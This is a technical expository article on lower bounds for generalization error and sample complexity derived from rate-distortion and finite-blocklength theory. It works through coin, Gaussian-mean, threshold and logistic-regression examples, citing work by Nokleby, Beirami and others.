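# Lower bounds on generalization error and sample complexity from rate-distortion and finite-blocklength theory

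## Learning from samples and compressing with loss

A learning algorithm takes a finite set of examples and returns a rule for predicting new ones. The rule is usually imperfect, and a lower bound on its error is a theorem that no algorithm of a stated kind can push the error below a certain level with a given number of examples. One family of these theorems comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. It draws on the theory of lossy compression, in which a description can be shortened by letting the copy differ from the original. In this view, a training set is a short, inexact description of the process that generated it, and learning is the attempt to reconstruct the process from that description. If the description carries too little information, no algorithm can reconstruct the process accurately.

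### Samples, loss and error

Predicting a coin flip illustrates most of the terms. The coin lands heads with unknown probability θ. The learner receives n independent flips, the *samples*, and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, its *hypothesis*, as a forecast of the next flip. A *loss* function scores each forecast against the outcome. Here, the loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. The average loss over new flips is θ(1 − θ) + (p − θ)². The first term would remain even if the learner knew θ exactly, and the second is the additional loss from not knowing θ.

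The *generalization error* of a hypothesis is its expected loss on new data or, where more useful, the excess of that loss over the best possible loss. For the coin, this excess is (p − θ)². The *generalization gap* is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. The literature often mixes the two names. For example, *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses "generalization error" for the difference between training loss and loss on new data, while *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) distinguishes the two terms.

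A lower bound on what learning can achieve has to concern the error itself rather than the gap, because a learner can always make the gap zero by learning nothing. For example, a learner that ignores the flips and always answers 0.5 has a loss of exactly 0.25 on every flip, old or new, so its gap is zero. But on a coin with θ = 0.9 its excess loss is 0.16, which is large. An upper bound on the gap is still useful, because adding it to the training loss gives an upper bound on the loss on new data.

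*Sample complexity* is the smallest number of samples with which a learner can meet a stated error target. Suppose the target for the coin is an expected excess loss of 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05 in the estimated bias. A learner that reports the fraction of heads has expected excess loss θ(1 − θ)/n, which is at most 1/(4n), so 100 flips suffice for any coin. This one learner is enough to prove an upper bound of 100 on the sample complexity, but proving a lower bound requires showing that no learner can meet the target with fewer samples than the bound.

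The number of flips needed depends on what the learner must guarantee. The *minimax risk* is the lowest error a learner can guarantee against the worst distribution in a class. For n flips of the coin it equals 1/(4(1 + √n)²), which a learner attains by moving the fraction of heads slightly towards one half and using the result as its estimate. The minimax risk falls to the target of 0.0025 at 81 flips. The *Bayes risk* is the lowest average error a learner can attain when the unknown distribution is drawn from a known *prior*, a probability distribution over the possibilities. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the Bayes risk is 1/(6(n + 2)), and the learner needs 65 flips to meet the target.

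The order of these numbers (65, 81, 100) holds in general. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so the Bayes risk under any prior is at most the minimax risk, which is at most the worst-case risk of any particular learner. To find a lower bound for the worst case, one can therefore choose a convenient prior and bound the average risk under it, though a poorly chosen prior gives a weak bound.

*Rate-Distortion Bounds on Bayes Risk in Supervised Learning* (Nokleby, Beirami and Calderbank, 2016) compares its lower bounds with the standard upper bounds for classifiers, which come from the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework. In a typical PAC result, the excess error probability after n samples is, with high probability, at most of order √(h/n), whatever the data distribution. Here h is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, the largest number of points the family can label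 in every possible way. The paper's lower bounds apply instead to the risk averaged over a prior, and they hold for any classifier. Because the two results bound different quantities, a gap between them may mean that one is loose, or that the average problem is easier than the worst one.

### Codes, entropy and mutual information

Lossy compression starts with a *source*, a random process that emits symbols. An *encoder* replaces each block of k symbols with one of M codewords, and a *decoder* reconstructs the block from the codeword alone. The *rate*, log₂M / k, is the number of bits used per source symbol. The *distortion* measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. For bits, it is usually the fraction reconstructed incorrectly.

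Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, gives the smallest interesting case. The source emits two fair bits and the codeword holds one, so the rate is 0.5. The encoder keeps the first bit and the decoder repeats it, returning 00 or 11. On average, a quarter of the bits are wrong. No other code of this length and rate does better, because a one-bit codeword allows only two reconstructions. At most two of the four equally likely sequences can therefore be recovered exactly, and each of the others has at least one of its two bits wrong.

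Working out what longer blocks allow requires a measure of information. The *entropy* of a random quantity is its average surprise, −∑ p log₂ p over its possible values. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, while a flip that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

*Mutual information*, written I(X; Y), is the entropy of X minus the average entropy that remains once Y is known. Let X be a fair bit and let Y be a copy that is wrong 11% of the time. Once Y is known, the remaining entropy of X is that of an event with probability 11%, which is almost exactly half a bit, so Y conveys about half a bit of information about X. The loss is much more than 11% because someone who sees only Y cannot tell whether it is wrong.

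If the copy is itself copied, again with 11% errors, the second copy, Z, disagrees with the original about 19.6% of the time and conveys 0.29 bits about it. This loss illustrates the *data-processing inequality*: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) stated for communication systems that no operation on the received signal, even a randomized one, raises the rate of information from the source. In learning, the inequality covers every algorithm that works from the training set alone, however much it computes and whether or not it uses independent randomness. It does not cover an algorithm with outside knowledge of the particular distribution, unless the prior already accounts for that knowledge.

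### The rate-distortion function

A continuous quantity such as the bias of a coin takes infinitely many binary digits to specify exactly. Shannon therefore asked for a rate relative to a tolerance. The *rate-distortion function* is

R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all ways of producing X̂ from X with average distortion at most D.

The minimum is over all conditional distributions of the reconstruction X̂ given the source symbol X that stay within the distortion limit. The minimizing distribution preserves the least information about the source.

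Shannon's theorem states that, for a source of independent, identically distributed symbols and under mild conditions on the distortion measure, codes with long enough blocks exist at any rate above R(D) with average distortion as close to D as desired. Below R(D), no code attains distortion D at any block length. Information theorists call a proof that some scheme reaches a limit an *achievability* result, and a proof that no scheme can pass it a *converse*.

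The converse is the half of the rate-distortion theorem that matters for learning. *Rate-distortion theory*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, proves it as a chain of inequalities. A codeword with M possible values has entropy at most log₂M, and it cannot convey more information about the source than its own entropy. The decoder works from the codeword alone, so by data processing the reconstruction conveys no more about the source than the codeword does. A reconstruction that meets the distortion target D must convey at least kR(D) bits about k independent symbols, because the rate-distortion function R(D) is defined as the minimum information per symbol needed to meet that target. Hence log₂M ≥ kR(D), however the encoder picks its codeword.

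For fair bits the formula is R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) is the entropy of an event of probability D and D is at most one half. The same notes illustrate this with a game in which a player sees 100 fair bits, may write down 50, and must later guess all 100. Storing half of the bits and guessing the rest gets 25% wrong, but since H(0.11) is about 0.5, the limit at this rate is near 11%. The notes give 11% as the error of the best strategy, although only very long blocks approach that figure and the best error for 100 bits is somewhat higher. Krishnamachari's two-bit code has the same rate, and 25% is the best possible error for blocks of two bits, so the whole difference between 25% and 11% comes from compressing many independent bits together.

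How quickly that penalty shrinks as k grows depends on the *dispersion*, the variance of the number of bits that individual source symbols need. The finite-block theory also replaces the requirement that average distortion be small with the requirement that distortion exceed a level d with probability at most ε. The lecture notes liken these two criteria to average-risk bounds and high-probability bounds in machine learning.

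### The Gaussian source

The most useful worked case is a source that emits normally distributed numbers with variance σ², where distortion is the squared error:

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) for D below σ², and 0 otherwise.

The rate is zero at distortion σ² because a decoder that always outputs the mean has expected squared error σ² and needs no bits.

The rest follows from a bound on *differential entropy*, the counterpart of entropy for quantities with a probability density. Among all quantities with variance v, the Gaussian has the largest differential entropy, ½ log₂(2πe·v). The source therefore has differential entropy ½ log₂(2πe·σ²). Once the reconstruction is known, only the error X − X̂ remains uncertain. Its mean square is at most D, so its differential entropy is at most ½ log₂(2πe·D). The information the reconstruction carries about the source is therefore at least the difference, ½ log₂(σ²/D)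 bits. Equality holds when the source equals the reconstruction plus independent Gaussian noise of variance D.

With σ² = 1, reducing the squared error from 1 to 0.01 takes ½ log₂100, or about 3.32, bits per number, and reducing it further to 0.0001 takes another 3.32. Each extra bit divides the squared error by four. These rates again apply to long blocks. The best way to store a single Gaussian number in one bit is to record which side of the mean it lies on and reconstruct it as 0.80σ above or below the mean. This leaves a squared error of 0.36σ², whereas long blocks at one bit per number approach 0.25σ².

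Real unknowns are seldom Gaussian, but the Gaussian formula still bounds their rate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* proves that no source of variance σ² needs a higher rate than the Gaussian under squared error. It also proves that R(D) falls below the Gaussian value by at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the source and a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. When that divergence is finite, the rate at small D still grows as ½ log₂(1/D), and only the constant changes. Describing an unknown parameter with a reasonable prior density therefore takes about 1.66 more bits for every tenfold reduction in squared error.

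### The training set as a codeword

In *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression*, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026) treat the dataset as the codeword, sampling as the encoding, learning as the decoding and generalization error as the distortion. Nokleby and his colleagues described learning in much the same way ten years earlier, with the true class probabilities as the source.

| Lossy compression | Learning | The coin |
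|---|---|---|
| Source symbol | Unknown distribution | Bias θ |
| Encoder | Sampling | Flipping the coin n times |
| Codeword | Training set | Record of the flips |
| Decoder | Learning algorithm | Rule that turns the record into a forecast |
| Reconstruction | Hypothesis | Forecast p |
| Distortion | Generalization error | (p − θ)² |

The top row requires treating the unknown distribution as random. A source symbol is random, but the distribution behind a dataset is ordinarily fixed, as Sugiyama and Uchida point out. Putting a prior on the distribution removes this mismatch, so the analogy fits most naturally with Bayes risk.

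The correspondence in the encoder row is weaker still. An ordinary encoder receives the source symbol and picks the codeword that describes it best. Training samples are drawn at random, without any such selection, which is why Nokleby and colleagues call them an "imperfect encoding".

The coin example shows how large the difference is. Suppose θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and an encoder knows it. With three bits, the encoder can name one of eight equal intervals, and a decoder that answers with the midpoint has an average squared error of 1/768. A learner working from random flips has a Bayes risk of 1/(6(n + 2)), so it needs 126 flips to match that. A fourth bit reduces the decoder's error to 1/3072, which the learner needs 510 flips to match. Each further bit roughly quadruples the number of flips needed, because nearly all the information in a long record is about the order of heads and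 tails, which has no bearing on θ.

Only the converse half of Shannon's theorem therefore carries over to random sampling. Its proof doesn't use the encoder's freedom to choose the codeword, and it gives lower bounds on sample size once one knows how much information n samples can supply. The achievability half fails to carry over because Shannon's proof that good codes exist relies on an encoder that fits the codeword to the source, so a rate-distortion bound on learning may not be achievable by any learner.

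## Information required against information supplied

The mutual information between the unknown distribution and the training set limits how well a learner can do, and it can be small even when the training set is long. Achieving error D requires at least R(D) of information, so comparing R(D) with the mutual information gives a lower bound on error. The proof takes two steps, and applying the bound mostly means calculating these two quantities. Below, information is in nats and logarithms are natural unless the unit is bits.

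### The core inequality

Let θ be the unknown distribution, or the parameter that identifies it, with a known prior. A sampling procedure produces a training set Zⁿ of n samples. The learner turns Zⁿ into a hypothesis θ̂, perhaps with the help of independent random numbers. Suppose that the loss, averaged over the prior, the samples and those random numbers, is at most D. Then

I(θ; Zⁿ) ≥ I(θ; θ̂) ≥ R(D).

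The left-hand inequality is data processing, since the hypothesis depends on θ only through the training set.

The right-hand inequality follows from the definition of the rate-distortion function. The prior, the sampling procedure and the learner together determine a joint distribution of θ and θ̂ whose average distortion is at most D. R(D) is the least mutual information among all joint distributions that meet this limit, so the learner's I(θ; θ̂) is at least R(D).

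Since R(D) never increases with D, the inequality implies that, for a given training set size n, the Bayes risk, and hence the minimax risk, is at least the smallest D for which R(D) ≤ I(θ; Zⁿ). For a fixed target error D, the sample complexity is at least the smallest n for which I(θ; Zⁿ) ≥ R(D).

Like the data processing inequality, the result holds for any learner that knows nothing about θ beyond the prior and the training set. The samples may depend on one another, and the learner may choose each query after seeing earlier answers.

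The result concerns averages only. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) describes I(θ; Zⁿ) as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior (the distribution of θ given the data) from the prior, averaged over all the datasets that the prior and the sampling could produce. A particular dataset can be far more informative than the average, and the inequality doesn't rule out a very small error on that dataset.

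For classifiers, Nokleby and colleagues use a slightly longer chain. Their source is W, the function that gives the true probability of each class for each input, and the learner outputs an estimate Ŵ. W is a function of θ, so data processing gives I(θ; Zⁿ) ≥ I(W; Ŵ), and I(W; Ŵ) is at least the rate-distortion function of W. The change matters when different values of θ produce the same class probabilities, because the learner then doesn't need to tell those values apart.

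The argument is older than its use in machine learning. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds on Bayes Risk in Decentralized Estimation* (2016) uses it to recover Seidler's earlier bounds on estimating a vector of parameters. Polyanskiy and Wu's graduate textbook, *Information Theory* (2023), has a chapter on it under the name "mutual information method". Nokleby, Beirami and Calderbank applied it to classifiers in *A rate-distortion framework for supervised learning* (2015).

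*Lecture-26*, a set of notes from the Indian Institute of Science, points out that the information required, R(D), depends only on the prior and the loss. The information supplied also depends on the prior, but its maximum over all priors, the *capacity*, depends only on how samples arise from θ. One can therefore calculate the capacity once and compare it with R(D) for many losses, though the bound is weaker whenever the actual prior supplies less information than the capacity.

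Much of the literature on generalization uses a different mutual information, the one between the training set and the learner's output. Nokleby and Beirami (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models*, contrast it with I(θ; Zⁿ). A large mutual information between the training set and the output means the output is sensitive to the particular training set, which weakens guarantees on the generalization gap, whereas a large I(θ; Zⁿ) means the samples are informative about the truth, which makes a small error possible.

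### A Gaussian mean

The inequality holds with equality when θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, each sample equals θ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the loss is squared error. The information required is then ½ ln(1/D).

The average of the n samples carries all the information they hold about θ. This average equals θ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/n, so its total variance is 1 + 1/n. The supply is the differential entropy of the average minus that of the noise:

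I(θ; Zⁿ) = ½ ln((1 + 1/n) / (1/n)) = ½ ln(1 + n).

The samples supply at least the required information when 1 + n ≥ 1/D, so a mean squared error of D = 0.01 requires at least 99 samples. The posterior mean, which is the sum of the samples divided by n + 1, has mean squared error exactly 1/(n + 1), so 99 samples are also enough.

IISc does the same calculation for d independent parameters with prior variance s. The lower bound on the total squared error is sd/(1 + sn), which again equals the Bayes risk. As s grows, the prior becomes less informative and the bound rises towards d/n. The sample average has error d/n for every θ, so d/n is the minimax risk.

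The bound is exact because both inequalities in the proof hold with equality. The posterior mean is a fixed multiple of the sample average, so it keeps all the information the samples carry about θ. The parameter θ equals the posterior mean plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1/(n + 1), so the two have the joint distribution that attains the Gaussian rate-distortion function.

Random samples can outperform a codeword that carries the same amount of information. Three real-valued samples supply ½ log₂4 = 1 bit about θ on average and allow a squared error of 0.25. The best one-bit codeword for a single Gaussian number leaves an error of 0.36, because it permits only two reconstructions, while the samples permit a continuous range.

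Each further sample adds less than the one before. The first supplies 0.35 nats, and the hundredth only 0.005.

### Smooth families of distributions

Logarithmic growth of this kind is typical when the probability of each sample varies smoothly with the parameters. The key quantity is the *Fisher information* J(θ), the variance of the derivative with respect to θ of the log-probability of one sample. When J(θ) is large, a small change in θ noticeably changes the distribution of the data. For a coin of bias θ, J(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)). With t parameters, J(θ) is a t × t matrix.

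Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, studied the relative entropy (another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true distribution of n observations and the mixture of distributions that a Bayesian with a given prior would use. They showed that it grows as (t/2) ln n plus a constant. Its average over the prior is exactly I(θ; Zⁿ), and Nokleby and colleagues use the result in this form:

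I(θ; Zⁿ) = (t/2) ln(n/2πe) + h(θ) + ½ E[ln det J(θ)] + o(1).

Here h(θ) is the differential entropy of the prior, and o(1) is a remainder that vanishes as n grows.

Mutual information is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior. After many samples the posterior is close to a Gaussian centred near the true value, with covariance matrix J(θ)⁻¹/n. The entropy of that Gaussian is (t/2) ln(2πe/n) − ½ ln det J(θ), and subtracting its average from h(θ) gives the formula. Roughly, n samples determine each parameter to within about 1/√n, which is enough to distinguish about √n values, so each parameter contributes about ln √n = ½ ln n to the mutual information.

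The prior affects only the constant. *Generalized mutual information and their reference priors under Csizar f-divergence* (2023) uses a second-order expansion of the log-likelihood to find that, for large n, the information supplied is largest under the *Jeffreys prior*, whose density is proportional to √det J(θ). Evaluating the formula under this prior therefore gives the approximate capacity.

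Nokleby and colleagues need two main conditions for the formula. The Fisher information matrix must be finite and invertible, and the maximum-likelihood estimate must approach a normal distribution around the true parameter, with errors of order 1/√n. Independence is less essential, because Lattimore and Hutter (2014) proved a comparable result for dependent data whose distribution changes over time, in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*.

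The coin with a uniformly distributed bias is a useful test because its exact Bayes risk after n flips is 1/(6(n + 2)). The entropy argument from the Gaussian source gives a general lower bound on the information required, R(D) ≥ h(θ) − ½ ln(2πeD), known as the *Shannon lower bound*. The uniform prior has h(θ) = 0, so a mean squared error of 0.0025 requires at least 1.58 nats, or about 2.3 bits. The Clarke–Barron formula gives the information supplied by n flips as ½ ln(n/2πe) + 1 nats, which reaches 1.58 at 55 flips.

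The true requirement is 65 flips, so the estimate of 55 is fairly close. But it is not a proven lower bound, because the calculation drops the remainder. Calculating the mutual information exactly gives a slightly larger supply at each n, and therefore a lower bound of 51.

Most of the difference between 51 and 65 persists at smaller targets. For one parameter, combining the Shannon lower bound with the Clarke–Barron formula cancels the entropy of the prior and leaves, for large n,

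D ≥ (1/n) · exp(−E[ln J(θ)]).

The right-hand side is the geometric mean, over the prior, of 1/(nJ(θ)), which is roughly the squared error of a good estimator when the parameter is θ. In smooth problems, the Bayes risk approaches the arithmetic mean of the same quantity, which is larger unless J(θ) is constant. In the Gaussian example J(θ) is constant, so the two means are equal. For the coin, the geometric mean of θ(1 − θ) is e⁻², or 0.135, and the arithmetic mean is 1/6, or 0.167, so the bound is about 19% too low however many flips the learner sees. The gap arises because random flips locate strongly biased coins more precisely than nearly fair ones, while an ideal encoder would give every coin the same precision.

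The remainder can cause larger errors when there are many parameters. Nokleby and colleagues consider a classifier for two Gaussian classes centred at θ and −θ in d dimensions, with noise variance σ² and a Gaussian prior of variance 1/d on each coordinate of θ. The data supply exactly (d/2) ln(1 + n/(dσ²)) nats of information, while the asymptotic formula gives (d/2) ln(n/(dσ²)). They note that the difference is negligible unless n is much smaller than dσ². With d = 1,000, σ² = 1 and n = 100, the exact value is about 48 nats, but the formula gives −1,151, which is impossible because mutual information cannot be negative. A lower bound built on the formula in this regime would be false, because it would understate the information the learner can obtain from the data.

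The information supplied can also be interpreted as extra prediction loss. In *How Well do Bayes Methods Work for On-Line Prediction of {±1} values?*, Haussler and Barron (1992) compare two forecasters who assign probabilities to labels one at a time. Each forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they assigned to the label that occurs. One is a Bayesian who knows only the prior, and the other, an "omniscient scientist", knows θ. When the prior is correct, the Bayesian's expected extra loss over n labels equals the mutual information between θ and those labels.

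Haussler and Barron found that the omniscient scientist's total loss usually grows in proportion to n, while the Bayesian's extra loss grows only logarithmically. In a smooth family, the extra loss on the nth label is therefore about t/(2n). A label adds information about θ only to the extent that knowing θ would have improved the forecast of that label, and after many labels this improvement is small.

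### Noiseless labels

The Clarke–Barron formula fails when the probability of a label jumps from 0 to 1 at a sharp boundary, since the Fisher information then doesn't exist. The main example is noiseless classification, where θ specifies a classifier that determines the label of every input.

*Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) measures the information in such labels through the *version space*, the set of classifiers consistent with every label so far. The *volume* of the version space is its probability under the prior. A new label that cuts the volume to a quarter supplies log₂4 = 2 bits. These contributions add up, so the total information is the negative logarithm of the remaining volume. Haussler and colleagues also prove that when the inputs are independent random draws, the expected information from each successive label never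 increases.

Averaging the total over classifiers and inputs gives the supply. Nokleby and Beirami show that, if the inputs themselves carry no information about θ, the supply equals H(Yⁿ | Xⁿ), the entropy of the n labels once the n inputs are known. This entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of ways in which the family of classifiers can label n points. *Sauer's lemma*, a result in combinatorics, limits that number for a family of VC dimension d_vc to (en/d_vc)^d_vc when n is at least d_vc. Hence

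I(θ; Zⁿ) ≤ d_vc ln(en/d_vc).

Without any restriction, n samples could be labeled in 2ⁿ ways, and the information supplied could grow by one bit per label. With a finite VC dimension, it grows at most logarithmically in n. The coefficient of log n can still be twice as large as in a smooth family with the same number of parameters, because a sharp boundary makes it possible to estimate a parameter from n samples to within about 1/n instead of 1/√n.

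The lower bound is too weak when the VC dimension overstates how fast the supply grows, whereas a large VC dimension usually makes learning guarantees more pessimistic. Nokleby and Beirami found this with classifiers that divide the plane by a line through the origin. These classifiers have VC dimension 2, so the cap on the supply grows as 2 ln n. But as the line makes a full turn, it crosses each of the n points twice, so there are at most 2n labelings and the supply is at most ln(2n). For 1,000 points, the VC cap is 20.8 bits and the direct count gives 11.0.

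A line through the origin in the plane has one free parameter, its angle. With the VC cap on the information supplied, the lower bound on error is of order 1/n². If the supply instead grows as ln n, the bound is of order 1/n, which matches the known upper bounds apart from a logarithmic factor. Nokleby and Beirami conjecture that for hyperplanes through the origin in d dimensions, the correct coefficient of ln n is d − 1, one less than the VC dimension.

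Noise in the training labels reduces the information they supply, sometimes by surprisingly little. Suppose errors flip some of the labels of an otherwise noiseless problem, independently of θ given the true labels. Nokleby and Beirami prove that the information lost equals the remaining uncertainty about which labels are wrong, given the inputs and the noisy labels. If the flips are independent and affect fewer than half the labels, a large sample reveals most of the errors, because a wrong label far from the boundary differs from its neighbours.

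Nokleby and Beirami argue that the remaining uncertainty vanishes as n grows, but for a single threshold on a line it converges to a positive constant, because the labels of the few points nearest the threshold always remain uncertain. This constant loss does not affect the logarithmic growth, but it changes the required sample size by a constant factor.

### Chosen queries and informed samplers

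The VC cap applies to inputs that carry no information about θ, such as independent random draws. It can fail when a learner chooses each input after seeing the earlier labels. Choosing an input adds no information, since the choice depends only on what the learner already has, but each binary label can add up to one bit, however many samples came before it. The n labels therefore supply at most n bits.

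A learner reaches the limit of one bit per label by always asking questions whose answers are equally likely to be yes or no. If noise flips each answer with probability 11%, the limit falls to about half a bit per label.

The loosest bound also covers a sampler that knows θ and chooses samples to communicate it. If a computer stores each sample in b bits, a training set of n samples has at most 2^(bn) possible values and so supplies at most bn bits. Sugiyama and Uchida measure a training set's size this way in their framework, which allows such a sampler. The bound also holds for random samples, but most of the b bits in each sample may then have nothing to do with θ.

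### A threshold on a line

A one-dimensional classifier shows how much these accounts can differ. Let θ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the label of an input x be 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise. The learner outputs an estimated threshold θ̂, and the loss is |θ − θ̂|. If new inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, this loss is the probability of a wrong label, because the classifier errs exactly when an input falls between θ and θ̂. The target is an average loss of D = 0.001.

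The demand comes from another Shannon lower bound. Among errors with mean absolute value D, the two-sided exponential, or Laplace, distribution has the largest differential entropy, ln(2eD). The prior is uniform on an interval of length 1 and has differential entropy 0. Therefore

R(D) ≥ −ln(2eD),

which is 5.21 nats, or about 7.5 bits, at the target.

Suppose first that the inputs are independent and uniform. They divide the interval into n + 1 gaps, and their labels show which gap contains θ but not where θ lies within it. The information gained is the negative logarithm of that gap's length. Nokleby and colleagues average this and obtain an exact supply of H(n+1) − 1 nats, where H(n+1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n+1) is a harmonic number. The supply first reaches 5.21 nats at n = 280.

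The Bayes risk can also be computed exactly. The best estimate of θ is the midpoint of the gap that contains it, and the average absolute error is a quarter of that gap's length. A long gap is more likely to contain θ than a short one, so the expected length of the gap around θ is 2/(n + 2), nearly twice the average gap length of 1/(n + 1). The Bayes risk is therefore 1/(2(n + 2)), and the learner needs 498 samples.

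Nokleby and colleagues overlook this effect and give the error as 1/(4(n + 1)). That formula would make 249 samples sufficient, which contradicts the lower bound of 280. Their final expression for the lower bound is also too small by a factor of two, so the two mistakes cancel and the ratio they report between the bound and the true value, about 0.56, is still correct.

That ratio is the product of two factors. The first is 2/e, or 0.74. It arises because the error within a gap is uniformly distributed, whereas the Shannon lower bound allows for a Laplace distribution, which reaches the same mean absolute error with less information. The second is 0.76 and arises because the gaps vary in length, just as varying precision weakens the bound for the coin.

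Spacing the inputs evenly makes every gap 1/(n + 1) long. The information supplied then rises to ln(n + 1) nats, and the Bayes risk is 1/(4(n + 1)), the formula that Nokleby and colleagues gave for random inputs. The lower bound on the sample size becomes 183, and the true requirement is 249.

A learner that chooses inputs one at a time does far better with binary search. It asks for the label at the midpoint of the remaining interval, discards the half that cannot contain θ, and repeats. After n labels the interval has length 2⁻ⁿ, and its midpoint has an average error of 2⁻ⁿ/4. Eight labels bring this to 1/1024, just below the target. With a cap of one bit per label, eight is also the minimum needed to supply 7.5 bits. The VC cap for eight labels would be only 4.4 bits.

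Labels of random inputs supply little information about θ because most of them are predictable. The nth label adds 1/(n + 1) nats on average, so the 280th adds about 0.005 bits. By then, almost every new input falls outside the gap that contains θ, so the earlier labels already determine its label. All 498 labels together carry 8.4 bits about θ, barely more than the 8 bits from eight labels of a binary search.

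With an informed sampler, one sample is enough. Suppose a computer stores each input in 32 bits and each label in one, so that b = 33. The sampler can choose an input as close to θ as 32 bits allow, and a learner designed for this arrangement reports that input as its estimate. The b-bit cap also gives a minimum of one sample, because the 7.5 bits required are fewer than the 33 that one sample can carry.

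| How the inputs arise | Supply from n samples | Lower bound on n | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform | H(n+1) − 1 nats | 280 | 498 |
| Evenly spaced in advance | ln(n + 1) nats | 183 | 249 |
| Chosen one at a time | at most n bits | 8 | 8 |
| Chosen by a sampler that knows θ | at most 33n bits | 1 | 1 |

The lower bounds are close to the true values when the account of the information supplied matches how the samples arise, but they can be very weak otherwise. One task with independent uniform inputs takes 498 samples. The VC cap of ln(en) nats and the cap of one bit per label are both valid for this task, and they give n ≥ 68 and n ≥ 8 respectively. The 33-bit cap gives only n ≥ 1.

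## How much information a classifier demands

Learning a coin's bias or a threshold means finding one number, and a one-line calculation with the Shannon lower bound gives the information required. A classifier, however, assigns class probabilities to every possible input, and an accuracy target constrains all of them at once. Nokleby and colleagues calculate the information required by reducing the classifier to its values at a few well-chosen inputs.

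### The function and its distortion

Their setting has M classes and a known family of joint distributions of inputs and labels, indexed by a parameter θ with a known prior. The learner sees n independent labeled examples. The source is the function W(y|x) = p(y|x,θ), the true probability of class y at input x, and the learner may use any method to produce an estimate Ŵ. The distortion at an input x is the L_p distance between the two lists of class probabilities:

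(∑ |W(y|x) − Ŵ(y|x)|^p)^(1/p), summed over the M classes.

With p = 1, this is the sum of the absolute errors. For two classes, it is twice the error in the probability of either class.

The independence of the samples affects only the information they supply. The prior matters more because the bound is on the average risk under that prior. A bound computed under one prior may not hold for the average risk under another, but it is still a lower bound on the minimax risk. A minimax lower bound for one family also holds for any larger family that contains it.

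A lower bound on the L₁ distance does not give a lower bound on classification error. The excess classification error is at most the L₁ distance, so a small distance guarantees good classification, but a learner can also classify well when the distance is large. For example, if the true probability of class 1 at some input is 0.9 and the learner estimates 0.6, the L₁ distance is 0.6, but the learner still picks the right class. Nokleby and colleagues defend using L₁ distance because users often need to know how confident a classification is, particularly when some mistakes are more serious than others.

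### Interpolation sets

In logistic regression with two classes and inputs in d dimensions, W(1|x) = 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀθ)), so the log-odds of class 1 are xᵀθ, which is linear in x. Suppose d = 2 and class 1 has probability 0.73 at the input (1, 0) and 0.88 at (0, 1). The log-odds at these inputs are 1 and 2, so θ = (1, 2). These two probabilities therefore determine the probability at every other input. At (1, 1), for example, the log-odds must be 3, which gives a probability of 0.95.

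An *interpolation set* is a finite set S of inputs at which the class probabilities, treated as random quantities under the prior, have a finite joint differential entropy. For logistic regression with a well-behaved prior, any d linearly independent inputs form one. If another input is added, the set no longer qualifies, because the first d probabilities determine the new one and so the joint density doesn't exist.

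An interpolation set is *sufficient* if the values at S carry all the information that Ŵ holds about W, as they do when they determine the whole function. The *interpolation dimension* d_I is the size of the smallest sufficient set; for logistic regression, it is d. It plays a role like that of the VC dimension, but it describes a family of data distributions rather than a family of classifiers. The interpolation set is a device for the proof; the learner sees only labels, not the probabilities at S.

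### Bounds on the rate

Let S contain s inputs, and let W(S) be the list of class probabilities at those inputs. The list has s(M − 1) entries, since the last class's probability follows from the others. Suppose the L_p risk, averaged over the prior and the training data, must be at most D at every input in some region that contains S. Then

R(D) ≥ h(W(S)) − s(M − 1) · [ln D + ln(2Γ(1 + 1/p)) + (1/p) ln(pe/(M − 1))],

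where Γ is the gamma function, or zero if the right-hand side is negative. For p = 1 this becomes

R(D) ≥ h(W(S)) − s(M − 1) ln(2eD/(M − 1)).

The first term, h(W(S)), measures how widely the prior spreads the probabilities at S. The second term is the largest entropy that the errors at S can have within the allowed error D. The proof divides D equally among M − 1 classes, and an error with mean absolute value D/(M − 1) has entropy at most ln(2eD/(M − 1)), which a Laplace distribution attains. Halving D therefore raises the bound by s(M − 1) bits.

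Nokleby and colleagues also state an upper bound,

R(D) ≤ −d_I(M − 1) ln min{D, 1/(M − 1)},

for families with a sufficient set of size d_I at which every combination of class probabilities can occur. It grows with ln(1/D) at the same rate as the lower bound with s = d_I, which would make the interpolation dimension the right measure of complexity. But the proof checks the error only at the inputs in S, and small errors there can become large elsewhere. In one-dimensional logistic regression, θ = 0.04 and θ = −0.04 give probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 at x = 1, but 0.98 and 0.02 at x = 100. The upper bound therefore needs a further condition on the inputs. Limits on learning use only the lower bound, so this gap doesn't affect them.

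The lower bound is unnecessarily loose when there are few classes, because it ignores the error in the last class's probability. With two classes, the two errors are equal in size, so each can have mean absolute value at most D/2, and the penalty per input falls from ln(2eD) to ln(eD). This doubles the lower bound on error and roughly quadruples the bound on sample size. Nokleby and colleagues include the last class's error in their noiseless example but not in the general theorem.

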